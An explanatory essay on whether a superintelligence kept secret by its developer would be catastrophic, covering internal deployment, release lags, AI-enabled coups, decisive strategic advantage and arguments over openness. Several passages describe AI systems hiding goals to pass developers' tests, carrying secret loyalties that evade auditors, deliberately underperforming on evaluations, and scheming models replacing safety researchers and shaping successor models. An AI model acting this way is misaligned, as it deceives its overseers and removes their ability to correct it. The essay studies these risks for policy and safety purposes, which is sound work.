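# Would a superintelligence kept secret by its developer be a catastrophe?

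## What the question asks

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually every field of thought. There is no evidence that one exists, in public or in secret. Several companies are trying to build one, and they run new AI systems internally before anyone else can use them. A company that succeeded could sell access to the system, announce it but keep it in-house, hand it to a government, or tell almost nobody. Writers on AI disagree about whether the last choice would be a catastrophe. They disagree partly because "secret" covers several quite different arrangements, and "catastrophe" can mean anything from human extinction to the quiet end of self-government.

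In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including general wisdom and social skills. A system that excels in only a few subjects does not qualify. In 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. But AI companies' internal models did not yet far surpass humans in almost every field, according to Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026), a Ukrainian account of reporting by the news site Axios.

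*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) adds to the older definition the requirement that a superintelligence be able to bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances far faster than present-day civilization does. A sceptic can accept the older definition and still deny that a superintelligence could change the world quickly, but that denial is self-contradictory under the 2018 definition.

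Much of the writing on secrecy is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a lower bar than superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AGI as performing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence as perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. Applying findings about AGI to a hidden superintelligence therefore requires extrapolation, and applying findings about present models requires even more.

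### Unreleased systems and hidden ones

Internal deployment means the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders ever get to use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses the term only for systems that nobody outside the developer can use. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, object that this leaves out models that customers can also buy but that do the company's most sensitive internal work, such as research on the next model. They prefer to call the developer-only systems "unreleased".

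The wider usage is useful in practice because the same model can behave very differently inside the company and outside it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that developers often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff may also let an internal system read the company's code or start training runs. Such a system may be released later or never. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, lists Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the models that appear to have been used inside their companies before release.

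A system is hidden if somebody deliberately keeps its existence or real capability from people outside a small group. An unreleased system can still be publicly known. Charnock and colleagues note that before Anthropic released its Mythos model, it published detailed test results and described a leap in the model's hacking ability. In November 2026, anyone who read the news could learn from articles such as BusinessToday's *'Stop training new models'* that OpenAI and Anthropic had internal models far more capable than their public ones. Both kinds of system give a few people exclusive access to the most capable AI, but when the system is hidden, everyone else is unaware of its existence or real capability.

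Legal theorists distinguish shallow secrets from deep ones. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew the distinction in 1988, and Pozen (2010) takes it up in *Deep Secrecy*. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her, but not what the boss said, faces a shallow secret. She can ask about it, search for it or complain. If she doesn't know about the meeting, the secret is deep and she can do none of these things. Pozen treats the two as ends of a continuum and places a secret on it by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

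Pozen was writing about governments, which owe their citizens an account of their conduct. A private company may not owe the public one, so applying his case against deep secrets to an AI developer requires further argument. His measures of a secret's depth still apply. A developer that says it is holding back a stronger model is keeping a shallow secret. If the public wrongly believes that the product on sale is the best system in existence, the secret is deep.

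### What a developer could hide, and from whom

According to Kwon and Casper, regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which internal systems a developer has, what those systems can do or how the developer uses them. A developer could hide any one of these without hiding the others.

A company can hide a system's existence by training it and announcing nothing. It has more ways to partly hide a system's capability. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), one AI researcher said that companies would train a large model, keep it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, meaning trained to imitate it. Half of the 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the matter expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, and 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and the question was about research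 ability, not superintelligence.

A disguised AI system also cannot use its full power in the open. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a fictional scenario in which companies secretly put general AI to work in public by passing it off as narrow AI, software for a single kind of task. The disguise works only while the system avoids being visibly superhuman at many things at once.

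Outsiders see least of how a system is used. A company might publish a model's test scores without disclosing what it uses the model for day to day. Charnock and colleagues list facts that would fill this gap, including how long the system runs without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and roughly how many employees have access. A developer could even conceal whom a well-known product serves, since a system with a secret loyalty works for one person or group while appearing to work for others.

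A developer could keep a superintelligence secret from any of several groups: the public, the government, rival companies or states, and most of its own staff. These groups do not find things out in a fixed order. California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, so officials may know something that voters do not. Rivals may also find out before lawmakers do. Kokotajlo (2025) notes in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

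A developer's motives for secrecy also depend on whom it is keeping the secret from. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay, suggests that a company might keep quiet to avoid making competitors race harder, to prevent a hostile state from stealing the system, or to stop its own government from shutting down or nationalising the project. Most employees could be unaware of the system too, if a very small team directed thousands of AI workers. The question therefore needs to specify from whom the system is secret. A system hidden from the public but open to an elected oversight committee is a different case from one that a foreign spy agency has heard of and the committee has not.

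### The release lag

Pozen asks how soon outsiders learn of a secret. The counterpart in AI is the release lag, the time between a developer first having a capability and the public learning of it or getting access to it. These can happen at different times, as with Mythos, where outsiders read about the capability before they could use it.

A delay between development and release can make steady progress look like a leap. If a company's systems improve a little every week but it releases a new model only twice a year, its staff see gradual improvement while everyone else sees two jumps a year. If progress speeds up and the release schedule stays the same, each jump gets larger. In the discussion below the essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, its writer made this argument and expected the usefulness of AI to grow continuously inside companies and discontinuously outside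 them. A commenter objected that predictable acceleration would not feel like a jump to anyone, and that a more intelligent system is not always more useful. The first half of the objection holds for shallow secrets, where outsiders know roughly how fast AI is progressing and can extrapolate. It does not hold for deep secrets, because outsiders do not know the rate of progress and so cannot predict the acceleration.

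If the public lags insiders by *L* months and capability doubles every *D* months, the public has 2^(−*L*/*D*) of the capability insiders have. Over a six-month lag, capability that doubles every three months doubles twice, which leaves the public with a quarter of what insiders have. If it doubles every month, it doubles six times, and the public has one sixty-fourth.

| Capability doubles every | Doublings during a six-month lag | What the public has, relative to insiders |
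|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.5 | about seven tenths |
| 6 months | 1 | one half |
| 3 months | 2 | one quarter |
| 1 month | 6 | one sixty-fourth |

The lag is the same in every row. A sixty-four-fold gap could open between a company and the public without the company becoming more secretive, if its research sped up while its release habits stayed the same.

Doubling is a simplification. Capability has no agreed unit, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) concede in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about their own equations. A system with "a quarter of the capability" might do nearly all of some jobs and none of others. Capability also doesn't have to grow at a constant rate.

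AI progress could also speed up sharply. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe an intelligence explosion as a period in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, so that advances that would have taken years arrive in months or less. They calculate that once AI does all AI research, the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half, if returns to research effort stay near historical estimates and nothing else gets in the way. At that pace, a six-month lag would contain as much progress as five years at today's rate. The estimate rests on limited data, and shortages of computing power or long training runs could prevent such a large speedup.

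### What would count as a catastrophe

A lead in AI becomes a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough to let its holder overcome all opposition and dominate the world. A holder who used this advantage might create a singleton, which Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A democratic world republic and a world dictatorship would both be singletons.

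Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment, and they insist that evidence for one is not evidence for another. It helps to separate outcomes in the same way here, though the list is somewhat different.

The highest threshold for a catastrophe is extinction or permanent loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and nobody can correct them. The two belong together because people could not repair the damage from either.

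The next possible catastrophe is the lock-in of rule by a few. Lock-in means that rulers, values or institutions become so firmly fixed that later generations cannot change them. Here the AI may do exactly what its owners want, and the danger comes from the owners. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think that almost all global power could end up with one country, one company or even one person. Bostrom says that a singleton might last forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge.

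War is a different threshold for catastrophe, since it can kill enormous numbers of people and still leave survivors who rebuild. It could start even if the hidden system did nothing. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They add that fear of a coming shift in power may make rivals quick to strike.

The lowest threshold is a lasting loss of self-government without mass death. People would still vote, prosper and grow old, but someone or something they could neither see nor influence would make decisions that shape their lives. Some political philosophers would call this domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere with you at will, whether or not it does. Bostrom imagined a superintelligent singleton that would be "virtually undetectable" in everyday life and would do no more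 than guarantee security or carry out a few other minimal tasks of government. He did not present it as a disaster, but it might be one by the standard of domination.

Two people could agree on everything that happens after a company secretly builds a superintelligence and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe, because they use different thresholds. In one hypothetical case, forty people at a company control an obedient superintelligence and tell no one. For ten years they use it to cure diseases and to influence legislation and markets in their own favour. Nobody dies as a result, and living standards rise. This is not a catastrophe if the test is extinction or lost control. It is one by the test of self-government if the arrangement lasts, and whether it counts as lock-in depends on whether anyone could still undo it in year eleven. If a rival state found out in year two and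 bombed the company's data centres, the case would also be a catastrophe by the test of war, even though the system and its owners had behaved no worse.

There are four main answers. The first is that it would be a catastrophe, because secret development makes both loss of control and the concentration of power more likely. Kokotajlo holds this view about AGI. The second is that a careful holder with a decisive lead could stabilise the world when rivalry or a new weapon threatened to destroy it, a possibility that Bostrom and colleagues take seriously. The third is that the secret would matter little, because experiments, supply chains and regulation would slow even a superhuman system, or because rivals would soon copy it or find countermeasures. The fourth is that the outcome depends on who holds the system, what they want and who can stop them.

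## How a hidden superintelligence could give its holders power

Forty people who control an obedient superintelligence do not yet control anyone outside their company. To gain that control, they would have to turn the system's abilities into money, political influence, access to other people's computers or armed force before rivals caught up or the government intervened. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that each step in a chain like this has to be argued for separately.

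### Why rulers have needed other people

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers fight for them, civil servants carry out their policies and workers keep the economy running, and any of these people can refuse. In a podcast interview, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson gave the example of Ghana, where military rulers became so unpopular that they ended up handing power back to a more democratic government. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace the people who stopped cooperating.

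A coup can take very few people. Davidson and colleagues mention one in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 that took 60 soldiers, and one in Ghana in 1981 that took ten. In the interview, Davidson explained such cases with the political scientist Naunihal Singh's theory that most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so they do what they expect other soldiers to do. Plotters who capture a radio station and announce that they have already won can therefore get other soldiers to go along, provided nobody contradicts them.

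Mature democracies rarely have military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Robot soldiers would have whatever loyalties their designers had built in. Davidson told Filan that 10% of an automated force could be enough for a coup, if those machines were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

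### How many workers one company could have

Davidson and colleagues estimate how much AI labour a single company could command in 2030. They start from the research group Epoch AI's forecast that the largest AI company will by then have the equivalent of 100 million H100s, a widely used AI chip. Each H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, all 100 million together perform about 10^23 operations per second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Dividing 10^23 by these estimates gives between one million and ten billion AI workers, each thinking at human speed.

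AI systems can also work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American worker works about 1,800, so each system can work as many hours as almost five people. For comparison, about 20 million people work full-time in research and development worldwide.

| Operations per second in a human brain | AI workers the company could run | Full-time human equivalents | Compared with the world's researchers |
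|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1 million | 5 million | one quarter |
| 10^15 | 100 million | 500 million | 25 times |
| 10^13 | 10 billion | 50 billion | 2,500 times |

Davidson and colleagues think the upper end of the range is more plausible, partly because AI that does AI research would probably find ways to get more work out of each chip. They conclude that one company could put orders of magnitude more labour into weapons research, hacking and strategy than the whole world does now. That follows easily from the bottom two rows of the table, but not from the top row, where the company's workforce is enormous for a single firm but could not out-research everyone else.

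The count assumes rather than shows that the AI matches top human experts for each operation it performs. It also assumes that the company uses all its chips to run AI workers, leaving none for training new models or serving customers. This would be awkward for a company keeping a secret, because its customers would notice if the product they paid for slowed down. Finally, the count adds up workers as if they never got in each other's way, but a million scientists sharing one laboratory would get less done than if they had enough laboratories for everyone.

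Speed and skill both push the estimate up. The company could run fewer copies at higher speed, and a system that thought ten times as fast as a person, around the clock, would do a month of human thinking every day. A superintelligence would also do the work better than any human expert, so a headcount understates what it could do.

### Access, loyalty and concealment

A large AI workforce does not concentrate power if everyone has one. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways the benefit could go to only a few people, and secrecy contributes to each in a different way.

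Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable AI. At present, a company's researchers need its best models to do their jobs. Once AI does the research, executives could do without the researchers and keep the models to themselves. If the system is also hidden, outsiders don't know it exists, so legislators do not demand safeguards, and banks and armies do not strengthen their defences against it. The executives could also instruct the system to do badly on tests. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in April 2025, companies had no duty to tell the public what their internal models could do. California now requires summaries, but these would be misleading if a developer had rigged its tests.

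AI systems have singular loyalty if they openly obey one person or a small group. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots follow his orders, and he wouldn't need a secret superintelligence to do so. Inside a company, singular loyalty helps keep a superintelligence secret. Engineers can object, resign or talk to a journalist, so if executives replaced them with obedient AI, far fewer people could expose the secret.

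An AI with a secret loyalty has to deceive its users about its intentions. In 2025, according to Davidson and colleagues, developers could already train AI systems to do this, but the deception was crude and easy to discover. Building a more sophisticated secret loyalty into a major model would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might talk. A hidden superintelligence could do the work alone, and it might hide the loyalty too well for auditors with weaker AI to find. It could then build the same loyalty into the next model it designed, and that model could pass it on to its successor. The company can't show the hidden system in public, but it can sell things the system designed, and a government or an army might buy one of these models. The plan is most vulnerable to detection, which researchers have begun to test in auditing experiments.

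### Power that nobody sees or checks

Stix and colleagues argue that power could build up inside an AI company without warning to outsiders. Major advances in AI have so far required large purchases of chips and other resources, which outsiders can observe. If AI systems improved themselves mainly by writing better software, their capability could increase rapidly in data centres the company already owned, and a government monitoring chip sales would see nothing unusual.

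They also think that the usual checks on companies would weaken. Regulators investigate at human speed, and regulations tend to arrive after the problem. A union can threaten a company only if the company needs its members, and developers could train AI workers never to strike. This could happen without executives planning it. Stix and colleagues imagine a few people with privileged access who begin with harmless uses and gradually start using the AI to serve their own ends.

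Governments might also unintentionally give a company power by coming to depend on its AI for strategic advice. A hidden system could write the advice that a public product delivered, though it could not be the official adviser itself.

All of this is conjecture. Keeping an intelligence explosion secret depends on software improvements being enough to produce it. If better AI also requires large experiments, the developer would need many more chips, which outsiders can count.

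### Money, politics, hacking and weapons

Davidson and colleagues estimate that about half of the world's output, some $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour. A company whose AI could do that work might capture much of that money. If the AI were secret, the company could not openly sell the AI's labour, but it could sell medicines or software the AI had invented. Davidson and colleagues describe a company that grows faster than the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country, possibly without breaking a law. Governments could try to break the company up, but antitrust cases often take years, and an executive could disguise the company's size by spreading its assets among subsidiaries and friendly firms.

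Gaining power through politics would require much less hardware. A system with superhuman political judgment could plan campaigns, write persuasive messages and find gaps in constitutional safeguards. Davidson and colleagues imagine a head of state who uses exclusive access to such a system to win landslide elections, spy on the population and prosecute opponents selectively, until he can dissolve the legislature with little resistance. Outsiders might attribute his early successes to talent.

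A group with a large lead in hacking could break into many systems at once, especially if the same AI had designed most of them and repeated its mistakes. But hackers can take over only what computers control. They could disable an army's equipment and steal its secrets, but human soldiers would still decide for themselves whom to obey. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* (2026) argues that Anthropic's Mythos model already reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption, though that falls far short of governing a country.

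Weapons research is the last of these routes. Anyone who wants to raise a private army today needs many people and a lot of time, so the authorities would notice. AI could design new weapons quickly, and automated factories could make them without workers who might raise the alarm. Even so, Davidson and colleagues think a chief executive would be less likely to set out to build a secret army than to build a large civilian industry first and convert it to military use when the government challenged him.

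They describe four ways to carry out a coup with military AI. Only one, a secret army, works in a country whose armed forces are still human. In the other three, the plotter commands, corrupts or hacks autonomous weapons that the state has already deployed. A hidden superintelligence would therefore be much more useful for a coup in a country that had automated its army.

### The argument for a decisive lead

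Seizing one country takes less than a decisive strategic advantage, which means a lead big enough to dominate the world. Bostrom's argument that a single AI project could get such a lead, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), depends on speed. He expresses the rate at which a system improves as a fraction:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI system improves is optimization power, the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by recalcitrance, which is how hard it is to improve. At first people supply the effort. According to the summary of his book in *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group, Bostrom expects a crossover point after which the AI itself supplies most of it. Every improvement to the AI then increases optimization power. He thinks recalcitrance will probably fall as well, and that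 the takeoff, meaning the rise from roughly human ability to superintelligence, is therefore more likely to take days, months or a few years than decades.

In past technological races, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead, according to *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an account of Bostrom's argument. Like the release lag, a lead of a fixed number of months becomes a larger lead in capability when progress accelerates. Suppose a leading project's capability takes twelve months to double, then six, then three, and so on, while a rival follows the same path three months behind. After 21 months the rival has half the leader's capability. Less than three months later it has about a ninth. Doubling times cannot keep halving forever, but the example shows how the first project could be far ahead even if the second has already begun its own takeoff.

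Bostrom thought that authorities could easily watch large projects but would struggle to trace a small one that was secret from the start. The most advanced AI now costs so much that a small, secret project is less likely to build it. Davidson and colleagues cite a plan to spend $500 billion on 20 data centres, which nobody could conceal. The modern equivalent of Bostrom's small secret project is a small group inside a large, well-known company.

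A developer with a decisive lead might not use it to take control. The United States did not conquer the world during the years when it alone had the atomic bomb. Bostrom considered a superintelligence more likely than a group of humans to use such a lead to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

### Whether others would catch up

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that any project could get so far ahead. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he argued that for most of history, people who invented something gained a significant advantage but not a decisive one. Others copied the invention or traded with the inventors for its benefits. Europeans led the Industrial Revolution, but they needed to trade with the rest of the world, and their innovations spread. Hanson thinks an AI could gain a decisive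 advantage only if it didn't need to trade or cooperate with anyone in any field.

He also thinks of intelligence as many separate skills. On this view, a breakthrough in one skill wouldn't put an AI ahead in all of them, just as Google's advances in software didn't put it ahead in every industry. General-purpose models have weakened this part of his case, since a single training run now improves a model at programming, law and mathematics together. His observation in *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) that projects have rarely kept a powerful technology secret for long is harder to dismiss.

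Davidson and colleagues give some evidence for Hanson's side. The computing needed to reach a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of three each year, so less wealthy groups can often match the best models one to two years later. More than twenty groups have trained models near the top since 2020, compared with four in the two decades before. But those groups could study the leaders' public products and papers. Imitators of a hidden system would have neither, though they could still learn about it from employees who change jobs or from spies who steal its secrets.

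Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, estimated in a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He considered such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A billion dollars is now a small budget for a leading AI company. By the same arithmetic, a company that spent $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump.

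A commenter on the post objected that conquest does not require outproducing everybody, since a project might need to overcome only the world's main armies, or might steal what it could not make. Christiano replied that a company which became economically dominant was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal everyone else's without serious repercussions. His reply works well for a company whose success is public, but less well for a hidden system, because a government cannot confiscate an asset it does not know about.

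Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that even a gradual takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. He supposed that AI makes technology advance ten to a hundred times as fast as it did in the Industrial Revolution. A lead of three years at the lower speed, or about four months at the higher one, would then equal thirty years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, if the leader kept its innovations to itself. The argument fails if leaks speed up as much as research does. Kokotajlo later wrote, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that one of the post's key arguments was importantly flawed. He restated it in an improved form and revised his overall view.

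### Slow institutions and slow matter

Even if nobody caught up with the holders, the world might respond slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on his work with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says he expects AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. A review of their work in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, explains the reasoning. Somebody has to invent a technology and turn it into a useful tool before whole professions can adopt it, and adoption usually takes longest. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, grants that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

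Slow adoption would hinder a plan to replace a country's soldiers and civil servants. It would matter much less to a chief executive who wanted to use the system as a strategist, because he could adopt it in an afternoon. A hidden system would not be in wide use, but its holders would need only a few institutions to depend on it.

Those few institutions are still made up of people with habits, rivalries and legal duties. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) criticize writers on AGI for treating human institutions as impurities that the technology will dissolve. A superintelligence might give its holder a brilliant plan to control the courts, but the holder would still need judges to go along with it.

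Physical work also limits how far ahead a developer could get. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science most, because researchers can advance them by reasoning or simulation. Drug development and particle physics would speed up less because they need slow or expensive experiments. The paper still predicts a century of technological progress within a decade. At that rate, a developer with a six-month lead would be ahead by about five years of progress at the normal pace. That would be worth a great deal of money, but an army with equipment five years newer than its enemies' would not necessarily defeat all of them together.

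Robots could ease the physical limits. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and could cost less than a dollar an hour after mass production. But someone would first have to build the factories, and outsiders would be able to see them.

### Whether more intelligence keeps paying

Each increase in intelligence might also help less than the last. A perfect player of noughts and crosses cannot improve, and a general who knows nothing about the enemy's position gains little from being cleverer. If politics and war are like this, a superintelligence might do only slightly better at them than a good human team.

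Chess, however, suggests that an advantage in ability still matters a great deal between programs that are both stronger than any human. Another commenter on KatjaGrace's post described a contest in which the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky, helped by an older chess program rated about 3050, lost 3.5–0.5 to a newer program rated 3290. But chess players see the whole board, and a program can practise millions of times at almost no expense, which nobody planning a coup could do against real generals.

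Returns to intelligence probably diminish least in hacking, where an attacker can test an idea on a copy of the software and see within seconds whether it works. In politics, feedback comes from elections and negotiations, which are rare and never repeat exactly. More intelligence would still help there, but even a superintelligence would have to guess about much of what it could not test.

### Using power without revealing it

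Holders benefit from a hidden system only by using it, and every use gives outsiders something to notice. One member of the reading group imagined a hedge fund that secretly built a self-improving AI. Other traders would notice the fund's success immediately, and investigators would soon discover that it had broken the law, all before the AI had learned how to influence politicians or defend itself.

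The fund could avoid attention by making less money. Investors admire a manager who beats the market by a few points every year, and they don't suspect a crime. Political advice is even harder to detect, because a politician can follow it without telling anyone where it came from. The holders could also hide the cause of effects that people do see, for example by presenting the AI's inventions as the work of a talented laboratory.

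However, holders who limit themselves to modest profits and close election wins may need many years to become powerful, and their lead may not last that long. If they hurry, they reveal themselves, so a shorter lead makes it harder to gain power while staying hidden.

According to Singh, coup plotters win by convincing everyone that they have already won, so they have to show their strength at the decisive moment. They need secrecy only until then. The danger to everyone else is that the coup might be the first clear evidence of the hidden system.

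### If the lead is only months

*The polarity problem*, a draft essay on whether one AI system would come to dominate, says the relevant comparison is between the time the first system needs to gain power and the time until the next one appears. A lead of a few months is worth more when AI speeds up research. Stix and colleagues describe a case in which AI help compresses a year of improvement in algorithms into six months, so a four-month lead would be worth eight months of ordinary progress. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that there is a 40% chance that software alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after AI takes over AI research. They compare that much progress to the difference between GPT-2, which wrote barely coherent text, and ChatGPT.

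From the first day, the holders could use the system as a workforce, replace their own staff with it and take its strategic advice. Hacking could also produce results within months. Using a short lead over rivals to take over a country would be difficult unless the army was already automated or the plotters already held high office. A head of state with such a system would be far more dangerous than a chief executive, because a head of state already has legal authority over soldiers and officials.

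Growing richer than the state would almost certainly take too long. If a company produced 1% of a country's output and doubled its production every year while the rest of the economy stood still, it would need between six and seven years to match the rest. Even if it doubled every three months, it would need about 20 months. Unless the company already owned a large automated industry, building a secret army would also take too long, because it would need time to build factories for its new designs.

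Secret loyalties are harder to judge. Armies take years to test, buy and deploy equipment, so a developer could not put its own agents throughout the armed forces during a lead of a few months. But a loyalty it planted in that time could remain in later models after the lead had gone. The developer would then need armies to deploy those models before anyone found the loyalty, and rivals and auditors who caught up with the developer might have tools good enough to find it.

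World domination is the hardest form of power to achieve in months, and the superintelligence's holders would probably have to turn a short lead into a long one. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a leading project could buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on its competitors or sabotage their work. Chip purchases are visible and legislation is slow. Sabotage could work quickly, but a rival state that traced it might treat it as an act of war. Gaining a decisive strategic advantage from a lead of months therefore depends largely on whether the hidden system could cripple every serious competitor without anyone discovering who did it.

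## Whether secrecy makes loss of control more likely

All the plans for gaining power described so far depend on the superintelligence obeying its holders. If it does not, the holders lose control along with everyone else. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues that secrecy makes this more likely because too few people would check the system. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) suggests that openness could also raise the risk by keeping rivals close behind, so that a developer cannot stop to make its system safe without risking its lead.

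### Too few people checking

Kokotajlo predicts that only a few teams inside an AI company, plus its leaders and security staff, would know what its newest systems could do. A few dozen people would be responsible for aligning the system, which means giving it the goals its developers intended, and for checking whether they had succeeded. Company leaders, and probably a few people from the White House, would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously and which fixes were worth making.

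At least one leading company already leaves decisions about risk to very few people. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026, the chief executive and one other officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development goes ahead. They need approval from the board and a separate trust only if their case relies heavily on the risks that other developers create anyway. Anthropic also promises to show the full assessments to its regular staff and, in some cases, to outside reviewers, but a secret project would have to give up most of that scrutiny.

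The leaders would also have incentives to believe good news about the system's safety. Kokotajlo imagines staff who propose retraining the system so that people could monitor its thoughts. The objections are that retraining would take a lot of time and money, would produce a weaker system and might not work, and that the system probably isn't thinking anything terrible. The leaders can carry on if they decide that the system is safe, but they have to admit that they have been taking huge risks if they decide that it isn't.

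Outside experts could challenge the developers, but any expert they consult might leak the secret. Kokotajlo recalls that some physicists in the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They did some calculations, argued, and correctly concluded that it was safe, so a small, secretive group can get an important question right. But the physicists could calculate the answer from the laws of physics, and developers have no comparable laws for predicting what goals a system will have after training.

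### Why one hidden failure is enough

Engineers often learn from failures. When a test rocket explodes, they find out what went wrong and build another. Kokotajlo thinks this works for only some alignment failures. If a system flatters its users, somebody complains and the developers retrain it. But if a system has goals its developers would reject, and understands that they would retrain it if they knew, it has a reason to behave well in their tests. If it does, they see nothing to fix, and each passed test encourages them to give the system more access.

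Suppose hurried development leaves 20 flaws in a system, and each has an independent 5% chance of making the system hide it. The chance that the system hides at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a good record of fixing ordinary flaws should not reassure us much. Once the system is more capable than its developers and has wide permissions, a single hidden flaw can be catastrophic.

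Stix and colleagues describe how such a flaw could lead to loss of control. A company might unknowingly use a scheming AI, one that covertly pursues its own goals, to automate its research and even to replace its safety researchers. The system could then gather resources and influence later models, while the remaining people relied on its work to judge whether it was safe.

Kokotajlo estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. If each reviewer independently had a 1% chance of spotting a particular flaw, 40 reviewers would have a 33% chance of finding it, and 400 would have a 98% chance. But real reviewers are not independent. If they all use the same tests and the system can fool those tests, even ten thousand reviewers will miss the flaw. Outsiders help most when they use different methods, and they are most likely to succeed before the system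 becomes superintelligent.

Public use also exposes problems. Kwon and Casper observe that companies often improve a released model after the public notices a problem, whereas internal use provides no such feedback. Ordinary users might never notice a flaw that the system was hiding, but they would put the system in many situations its developers had not thought to test.

### What Kokotajlo wants disclosed

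Kokotajlo used to think openness was dangerous because he expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not the leader announces its progress. He also expects the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project, in which case secrecy would shut out critics without slowing the main competitor.

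He had also pictured openness too simply, as a scale from published code to secrecy. He now favours a compromise in which the public knows what the latest systems can do and scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights. These are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it.

He proposes that chief executives publicly promise not to build AGI in secret, and that a company publish its best internal results once its systems pass certain test scores. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. The company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission.

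Kokotajlo admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this cost. A safety case does little to help a rival build a better model. He also admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, though they would hear from a much wider range of critics. This is a weakness in the proposal, because if the leaders are determined to believe their system is safe, publishing the objections won't change the outcome unless a government, the staff or the public can make them listen.

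### Why a lead might make development safer

Bostrom argues that if developers published their code and ideas as soon as they had them, they would differ mainly in computing power and data. More of them would then be close to building a superintelligence at the same time.

The size of a developer's lead matters if some of the safety work has to come last. In Bostrom's example, a team needs six months to design, install and test its controls after the rest of the AI works. A team that is nine months ahead can do this and still finish three months before anyone else. If it is only two months ahead, a rival that skips the safety work will launch an uncontrolled system four months before the careful team is ready.

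More rivals make this worse, because only one has to be careless. If each rival independently has a one-in-five chance of skipping the work, the chance that at least one skips it is 20% with one rival and 89% with ten. Bostrom adds that a larger group would find it harder to agree to wait.

Safety measures can also make a system less useful. Bostrom imagines a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a close rival would fall behind if it used the safe one, but a developer with a large lead could use it for a while and spend the time finding better controls or negotiating limits on unsafe systems.

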